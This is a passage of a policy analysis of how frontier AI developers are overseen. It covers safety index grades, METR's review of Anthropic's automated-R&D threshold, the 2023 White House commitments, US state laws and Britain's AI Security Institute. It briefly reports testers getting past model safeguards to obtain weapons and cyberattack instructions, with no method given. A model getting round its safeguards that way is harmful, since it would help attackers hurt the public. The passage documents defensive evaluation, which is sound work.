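The letter grades exaggerate some of the differences between companies. OpenAI missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02 points, and Meta cleared the 1.3 needed for a D+ by the same margin. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, where the leading companies do best. A company could therefore raise its grade somewhat by publishing more about its practices without changing them.

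It is hard to find a change that any company made because of its grade. Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is a possible example, but part of it came from xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. The Future of Life Institute attributes OpenAI's lead in risk assessment to a broader set of tests and more work with outside testers. These are real improvements, but OpenAI may have wanted them anyway. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, which were their most demanding promises.

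A ranking gives a company a reason to improve only if someone the company depends on cares about the result. Because a ranking compares companies with one another, Anthropic can advertise first place with a C+, and the leading companies can all weaken the same commitment without losing their places.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has been able to check a company's public statements against its internal records. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports and has outsiders review parts of them. In May 2026, METR published its review of a section of the February report in which Anthropic argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research (METR, 2026). METR issued an original and an updated version of the review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated version.

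In November the two disagreed over a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research could produce much more powerful models before anyone knows how to control them. Anthropic therefore promised extra precautions if AI helped to double the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a doubling means the company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

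The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic also gave METR a more detailed private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differ. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

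METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considered it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", which was accurate but could equally have described a factor of 1.2.

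On the same day, METR released a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, it had examined internal training records and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main statistical estimate was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80 percent of the increase was due to AI. The news agency AP (2026) reported the main finding the same day.

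Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to say it had met the threshold. The timing is weak evidence that METR prompted this, because Anthropic had already written in an amendment of 2 November, three days before METR published anything about it, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The two also relied on different evidence. METR had criticised how Anthropic described acceleration already visible in its data, while Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The 9 November system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, still stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

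METR could have influenced Anthropic before publication, because its researchers had been questioning the company's staff since 12 August and Anthropic had to read the findings to decide what to redact. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He may have changed his mind because of METR or reached the same view independently from the same data, and neither organisation has published anything that shows which. On 6 November, Cotra (2026), who has colleagues at METR but did not work on the study, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Public arguments like this may have made it harder for Anthropic to wait.

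The share offering is another possible cause. Under US law, investors can sue a company whose prospectus contains a material misstatement or omission, so Anthropic had a strong reason to correct the document whether or not METR embarrassed it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, which fits this explanation. METR's work may still have mattered, since a company takes a greater legal risk if it tells investors something that a credible outsider's published work contradicts.

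METR's access also had conditions. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though Anthropic did neither. In November METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Government testers who depend on a developer's consent face the same bargain, because a company that shares internal data will want some control over what becomes public.

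Meeting the threshold also committed Anthropic to fairly little. According to Zinner, the company plans to record all critical development activity, use AI to look for security threats and dangerous behaviour, and test its models more systematically. It has separate, stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but will not promise to follow them on its own. If the threshold had required a pause in training, Anthropic would have had much more reason to resist METR's interpretation.

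### Reputation in Anthropic's prospectus

The risk section of a prospectus shows what a company thinks investors need to know. Lawyers write it partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so listing a risk there does not prove that executives worry about it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of threats to the business in the roughly 300-page filing. In the filing, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

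Anthropic thus expects its reputation to affect its sales, as the publicity lever requires. But this damage would come from a dispute with the government, in which Anthropic refused to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its position on AI safety could itself bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A developer can evidently lose standing with one audience by doing what another wants, and an oversight body cannot choose which audience reacts to its findings.

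Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a serious AI accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company said much less about the risks to everyone else. That is normal for a prospectus, which exists to inform people who might buy shares, so stock-market disclosure will not give an oversight body most of the information it needs about dangers to the public.

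Anthropic's ownership structure weakens investors' influence further. Its *Form S-1* (2026) reports that the co-founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters and that a separate trust of financially disinterested members can choose most of the board. Shareholders troubled by a critical safety report can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but they cannot easily replace its managers. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

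### When publicity changes behaviour

None of the AI cases has a comparison group, so they cannot show what the companies would have done without publicity. *Regulation by Shaming*, a 2020 paper by the economist Matthew Johnson, provides a better test from American workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety inspectorate, began issuing press releases about employers it had caught breaking the rules. It generally did so only if the proposed fine reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Local newspapers and trade publications often covered the releases.

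An employer facing a fine of $41,000 is much like one facing $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened at workplaces near each. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and there were fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

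This is strong evidence that publicity can deter other companies, but OSHA had advantages that AISI and CAISI lack. Its press releases reported breaches of binding law that had led to substantial fines, and employers who read them knew that the same inspectors could visit them next. The study therefore cannot show how well publicity would work without the threat of sanctions. Like CAISI, OSHA depended on politicians' support, and it issued far fewer releases after the administration changed in 2017.

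Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried mainly about their workers. Employers needed the people who were at risk, and those people could demand higher pay, organise or leave if they learned that their workplace was dangerous.

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied companies penalised by Britain's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange. Neither body announced a case until it had imposed a penalty, so investors usually learned of the offence and the punishment together. The researchers measured how much further each company's share price then fell than market movements would predict. They subtracted the fine and any compensation, and treated the rest as damage to the company's reputation.

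For example, if a company that owes no compensation loses £20 million in value after a £2 million fine, its reputational loss is £18 million. This is nine times the fine, close to the average the researchers found. The losses followed offences that harmed customers or investors. Shares suffered no comparable loss when the victims had no dealings with the company.

The difference makes commercial sense. A customer who learns that a bank has sold worthless insurance will expect to be cheated next and take their business elsewhere. They may disapprove if the bank fails to spot money laundering, but their savings are no less safe. Similarly, a 2005 American study by Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies caught breaking environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which left little sign of a separate reputational loss.

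Some AI risks fall on customers. A business whose AI agent leaks its data will want a different supplier, so a finding like CAISI's on hijacked agents could reduce an American developer's sales. But the dangers that led governments to set up bodies such as AISI fall largely on people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a pathogen that a terrorist used a model to design. Such a model may remain just as useful to customers, and a safeguard that sometimes blocks legitimate biology questions could make it less useful. For these risks, the British results imply that a published warning would have little effect on a developer's share price unless investors expected lawsuits or new laws to follow.

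That matters even if publicity is one lever among several. The hypothetical developer in the first section faced expected losses of $6 million from a damaging report, $10 million from lost government contracts and $10 million from a new law. The $26 million total exceeded the $20 million cost of a test. If the report concerned a danger to outsiders and customers ignored it, the $6 million loss would disappear. The remaining losses would only equal the cost of the test, so the developer would no longer have a financial reason to agree to it.

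The financial study covers ordinary misconduct by firms that mostly stayed in business, so it may underestimate the reaction to a mass-casualty attack. Customers also sometimes respond to a company's principles, as they did during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The executives Fisse and Braithwaite interviewed cared about their reputations even when a scandal had cost their companies little, so share prices do not capture everything that executives value.

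Employees may be a better audience than customers for warnings about risks to outsiders. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom have strong views about safety and could easily find work at a rival. If a critical AISI report made even a few of them leave, that might hurt the developer more than a brief fall in sales. The employers in Johnson's study feared a similar reaction, but their workers were protecting themselves, whereas AI researchers would have to give up a well-paid job mainly for other people's sake.

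## The 2023 White House commitments and the threat of legislation

A critical report does little commercial harm to a developer whose customers are not the people in danger. A law can protect those people whether or not customers care, so the threat of legislation could be a stronger lever than publicity. The Biden administration relied partly on such a threat in July 2023, when seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. By then political scientists and economists had been studying such threats for about thirty years, often in environmental policy.

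### The shadow of hierarchy

The phrase "shadow of hierarchy" comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, Scharpf (1993) asked why modern societies coordinate more than markets, communities and direct orders can explain. Part of his answer was that many negotiations take place within a hierarchy. Two ministries that disagree about a new road, for example, have good reason to reach a deal if the cabinet will otherwise decide for them. Applied to industry, the phrase means that firms are under pressure to regulate themselves because the state can legislate if they do not.

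Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, stress that this pressure depends on how likely firms think it is that legislators will carry out the threat, and in what form. They also expect governments to have less control where the technology is complex, or where several authorities want different things from the same firms. Both conditions hold for frontier AI in the US.

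Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, tested the idea on the European paper and PVC industries. In both, the threat of legislation prompted firms to offer environmental agreements. Once the offers had prevented legislation, the state had little control over what firms did next. The two industries performed differently because their markets rewarded compliance differently, and monitoring by campaign groups was not enough by itself. The threat of legislation may therefore be more effective at getting an industry to make promises than at getting it to keep them.

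A threat of legislation can fail to produce even a voluntary commitment. Meyer describes an attempt at self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves containers between ships, trains and lorries. The industry found the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible and the circumstances were favourable, but the self-regulation that the theory predicts did not follow.

### How much a firm will promise

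The inequality in the first section treated the cost of complying as fixed, but a firm negotiating a voluntary agreement can also bargain over how much to do. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this bargain in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and again in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In simplified form, a firm accepts a voluntary standard s if

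C(s) ≤ p × K

where C(s) is the cost of meeting the standard, p is the probability of legislation if there is no agreement, and K is what the legislation would cost the firm.

Suppose a law would require ten weeks of testing before each launch, at $5 million a week, so K is $50 million. Voluntary testing costs $4 million a week because the developer can organise it as it likes. If the chance of a law is 10 percent, refusing has an expected cost of $5 million, and the developer will agree to little more than a week of tests. At 40 percent it will agree to five weeks. At 80 percent it will agree to all ten, so the government gets the full testing period without passing the law.

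These terms are the most the developer would accept, and a government that bargains badly will get less. Segerson and Miceli found that if a law is likely enough, an agreement can reach the best standard for society but is not guaranteed to. With several firms, free riding can prevent any agreement.

In *Legislative Threats*, the legal scholar Halfteck (2006) drew on ten cases from different areas of policy. Legislators sometimes threaten an industry openly and sometimes only hint, and firms may also act in anticipation. A threat to legislate implies a promise not to legislate if the firms comply, so Halfteck treats the result as an informal bargain. The threat works only if the firms believe that the legislator is serious and that the bill has a reasonable chance of becoming law.

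This bargain can serve the public badly. A firm that fears a strict law can make a modest pledge early, which gives officials a reason to drop the bill. Legislation then becomes less likely, and the firm would accept only a lower standard in any later negotiation. Firms can also lobby against the bill directly. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the probability of legislation as the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. The result is fairly reassuring: the agreement that emerges still improves welfare and is more efficient than the pollution quota that legislators had threatened. This may not hold for AI, because many of the promises that companies made in 2023 were too vague for a regulator to measure, as it can with pollution.

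### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. The original text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

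Regulation seemed possible in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the government should license powerful models, and in September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's (CSIS) comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that the EU was also rewriting its AI Act to cover generative models. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government.

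But the threat behind the commitments was vague. The White House said it would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe", but did not specify what would happen to a company that refused. It was also badly placed to offer the bargain that Halfteck describes, because a president cannot pass a law or promise that Congress won't pass one. And OpenAI was publicly asking for a licensing law, which would be odd if it were trying to avoid one. It may have wanted a part in writing the rules, or expected licences to burden smaller rivals more.

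### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if it had published the evidence itself, so leaks and press reports did not count.

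| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Publish models' capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangers, internally and with outsiders | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
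| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0 percent on average, compared with 44.6 percent for those that signed in September. The two extra months can hardly explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signers' businesses better. Inflection, with 36.7 percent, was the only early signer that scored poorly. The other six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments,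 so the effects of early signing and membership are almost impossible to separate.

Some of the highest scores mean little. One company received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, though it makes no models that produce them. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but such reports also help them advertise.

Model weights are the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives the average score for protecting weights as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the tables. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. Secrecy may explain some of the low scores, since a detailed description of security measures could help a thief. Several signatories also hardly develop models of their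 own, so the commitment made little sense for them.

Secrecy is a poor explanation for the low score on outside reports of flaws, because a company that offers a reward for finding flaws wants as many people as possible to know about it. Eight companies scored zero. Salesforce cited its existing reward programme but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems, so the researchers withheld the point.

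For a testing body, the most important indicator is whether companies shared non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through their separate testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The White House commitments did not by themselves give the institute access to any company's models.

Wang and colleagues measured public disclosure because outsiders could see little else. The White House had not set up a system for checking compliance, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have scored zero on other promises that it kept privately. It could also have earned points for things it was already doing. OpenAI, for example, had described outside testing of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed.

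The scores therefore cannot show what the threat of legislation achieved. Measuring that would require a record of each company's practices before July 2023 and a comparison with similar companies that faced no threat. The researchers recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months later, stating what they changed because of their commitments.

### When the federal threat receded

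President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 but left the companies' commitments alone. His administration then opposed AI regulation in general. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommended restricting AI funding for states with burdensome rules. That summer Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override them.

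Developers did not immediately lose interest in their pledges once legislation became this unlikely, although the theory implies that they should have. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists the safety documents that companies released around the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks for managing risk, and Google DeepMind updated its own. They had reasons apart from American law, since many had promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024 and the EU AI Act had already passed.

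But some companies weakened their promises. Wildeford notes that Google dropped its commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and a more complex geopolitical landscape. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's change was the most revealing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version in which this promise was no longer unconditional. The company argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace, and pointed out that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and that federal discussion of safety had made little progress. A law binding its rivals would have removed much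 of the reason it gave, which is how the shadow of hierarchy is supposed to help a company that wants to be careful. Competition might still have led Anthropic to the same decision under any president.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI, from court rulings on sentencing software to nuclear-style inspection, and considers developers' voluntary commitments the weakest design. They are also the arrangement in use for the most capable models. Existing law gives them some force. Wildeford explains that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a careless developer could be judged against a precaution that most developers have promised to take. That would help accident victims win compensation, but it would not give a testing body access to a model beforehand.

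### Three states carry out the threat

California nearly enacted a much stricter law first. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely and imposed duties on the data centres that trained it. The industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, and its emphasis on transparency informed the bill he signed a year later.

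That law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and state whether they used outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

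SB 53 makes a developer's own framework enforceable, because breaking it counts as a violation. This partly solves the problem Héritier and Eckert identified, that firms make promises under threat and then relax. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic's change of policy.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the maximums in the version the legislature passed. CSIS notes that whistleblower protection was removed from the final text.

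Illinois went further on outside evaluation. CSIS reports that SB 315, approved in 2026, requires frontier developers to undergo third-party evaluation. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the evaluations begin in 2028. California and New York had considered the same requirement but dropped it after industry opposition. SB 315 otherwise resembles SB 53, with the same two deadlines for reporting incidents and similar whistleblower protections.

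The fines are tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty would not persuade the hypothetical developer in the first section to accept a $20 million test, but the state laws do not require such a test. They require developers to write a framework and report incidents, which costs little, so a small fine and the embarrassment of breaking the law may be enough to make them comply.

According to CSIS, the strictest state proposals failed, while the ones that became law largely resembled what leading companies already did. The companies' pledges seem to have influenced what legislators thought reasonable to demand, though they did not prevent legislation. Wildeford interprets voluntary practice more favourably, arguing that it shows which rules are workable before they become compulsory, as happened when early airlines' safety standards became the basis of federal aviation rules. Either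 way, none of the three laws requires a developer to give CAISI a model before release.

### The threat in late 2026

Federal rules briefly became a prospect again in the spring of 2026. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House began to consider government review of the most capable models before release. Around the same time, CSIS reports, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements to let CAISI test their models before launch. The theory predicts such agreements when compulsory rules become more likely, though the companies may also have concluded from Mythos that they needed the tests. In June the president signed an order that created only a voluntary framework.

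Congress has considered two measures that would write CAISI's role into law. The more ambitious is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license the organisations that audit frontier developers. These developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Transformer reported in the summer that the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws.

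The smaller measure, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise only $20 million. Some members wanted more money, but a House rule capped the amount. The bill would also require a study of whether CAISI should have more powers and be moved to a different part of government. Both measures have little time left, since they will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

Developers have meanwhile proposed federal laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, recommends a national law built on the three state laws, with annual audits and enforceable penalties. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, and developers would have to publish the findings and their response. This resembles the duty to reply to the NTSB, but it would bind the company directly. CAISI could recommend changes but not block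 a launch. If it missed its deadline, which might happen often on its present budget, a developer could go ahead without penalty.

In return, OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. A company that faces different rules in California, New York and Illinois may welcome a mild federal law, so threatening to pass one puts little pressure on it. The pressure comes from the possibility of a stricter federal law, or of more states following Illinois.

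Anthropic had earlier proposed more modest rules in its Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which it published while the states were debating their main bills and recommended to state, federal and international legislators. The framework would require only the largest developers to assess and reduce severe risks, publish their safety plans and protect whistleblowers. CSIS considers it one of the two lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared, and finds it surprising that the framework does not require developers to protect model weights.

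Developers and their investors are also trying to influence who sits in Congress. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes a patchwork of state rules, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Donors would probably not spend this much if they thought legislation had no chance of passing. But the money can also reduce that chance, as in the lobbying model, because a legislator who carries out a threat may face a well-funded campaign at the next election.

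A serious accident could change the odds quickly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until some frightening event suddenly creates interest in strengthening CAISI. A developer planning several years ahead has to allow for this, but it has less reason to let the possibility affect next month's launch, particularly if a rival is just as likely to cause the accident.

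## Britain's AI Security Institute and the law that was not introduced

Labour won a large Commons majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. A British government with such a majority can usually pass the laws it promises, whereas Congress may refuse to pass a law that a US president has promised. Frontier developers therefore had good reason to expect a British law. By early December 2026 the British government had still not introduced a bill. AISI has meanwhile had to win access to unreleased models by being useful to the companies that own them.

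### What AISI offers developers

A developer that lends AISI a model gets a security test from people it would otherwise have to recruit. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has roughly 100 staff, drawn from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has attracted them despite paying less than the private sector. Some specialise in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to trick AI systems into misbehaving. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that they look for vulnerabilities in a model's safeguards and help the developer strengthen them. It describes this work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

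AISI's connection with the intelligence services is harder for developers to get elsewhere. Suppose a model explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The developer's own biologists can check whether the explanation is correct, but they may not know whether it supplies the step that a particular terrorist group lacks, while officials who read secret intelligence might. AISI works on emerging threats with Britain's national security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security.

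AISI's tests have also produced results that developers can use. The Star reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its testers got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. If AISI reports a flaw privately before launch, the developer has a chance to fix it before a criminal or a journalist finds it.

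The AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers can therefore take a technique that worked on one company's model and try it on another's, whereas a developer's own staff rarely see a rival's model before it is released.

### From Bletchley to Mythos Preview

The institute began in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government held an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Developers at the summit agreed to submit new models to the institute, but the agreement had no legal force. The Commons science committee found that, by May 2024, the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that refused to submit its models. Its chair added, in a statement carried by Wired-Gov, that ministers should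 be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

Access then improved. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024, and later that year it tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. Access was still uneven in 2025, when the institute appears to have received Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release.

AISI's best-known test came in April 2026, when it evaluated the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos. The test was a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If every step were equally difficult and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at about 96 percent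 of individual steps to finish three times in ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, but they were enough to show ministers that a model could carry out such an attack from beginning to end.

According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. "Engaged" is a looser word than "tested" and could mean anything from a briefing to weeks of access.

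AISI also found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before Anthropic launched the models. Peers objected in the House of Lords that the company had released them anyway. A successful attack does not by itself justify cancelling a launch, because the developer may be able to fix the weakness or limit who can use the model. But Anthropic alone decided whether its response was good enough.

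### The bill that ministers kept postponing

Before it came to power, Labour wanted to replace voluntary testing with a legal duty. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, said a Labour government would require developers to share their safety test results with officials. The party's manifesto that June promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

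The new government's first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads planned laws to Parliament, said in July 2024 that ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation, but it did not include an AI bill. That November Kyle, by then technology secretary, said a bill would follow within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, written while officials were drafting the bill, describes the bill's purpose as protecting public safety from frontier AI without holding back innovation.

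Ministers delayed the bill in early 2025, reportedly because they wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June they delayed it for at least another year and planned a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which musicians and writers were fighting the AI industry over.

By July 2025 the government was also giving a reason not to have such a law at all. When an MP asked whether AISI would receive statutory powers, the technology minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Under this approach, the financial regulator would supervise a bank's chatbot and the medicines regulator would supervise software that diagnoses patients. Neither would test a general-purpose model before its developer launched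 it. The Tony Blair Institute had already pointed out that many regulators lacked the money, powers and technical knowledge for AI, and suggested that frontier models might need a more centralised approach.

Ministers continued to rely on existing rules in 2026. In January Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered a question about safeguards by listing the laws on data protection, competition, equality and online safety, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2026). The King's Speech in May contained no frontier AI bill. In June Lord Holmes opened a debate on AI in the House of Lords. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, began with AI's potential to raise productivity and drive economic growth, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

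Work on the bill lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister. Andy Burnham replaced him in July and gave Narayan a more senior job as a minister for AI who attends Cabinet, but Burnham has not announced a bill either.

A developer following these events would have thought a British law less and less likely. But AISI still had access to models in April 2026, more than a year after the first delay, when it tested Mythos Preview. By then, developers were probably motivated more by interest in AISI's findings and in good relations with the British government than by fear of the bill.

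### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, but only to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute in this way, but the Gemini case suggests that earlier access may have been less complete than that claim implies. TNW, which summarised the report, had not verified it independently.

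The company has not publicly explained its decision. British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and might see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology. McBride expected more refusals and called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

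Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. None of them claimed to know Anthropic's reasons, and a tight launch schedule could also explain a single missed test.

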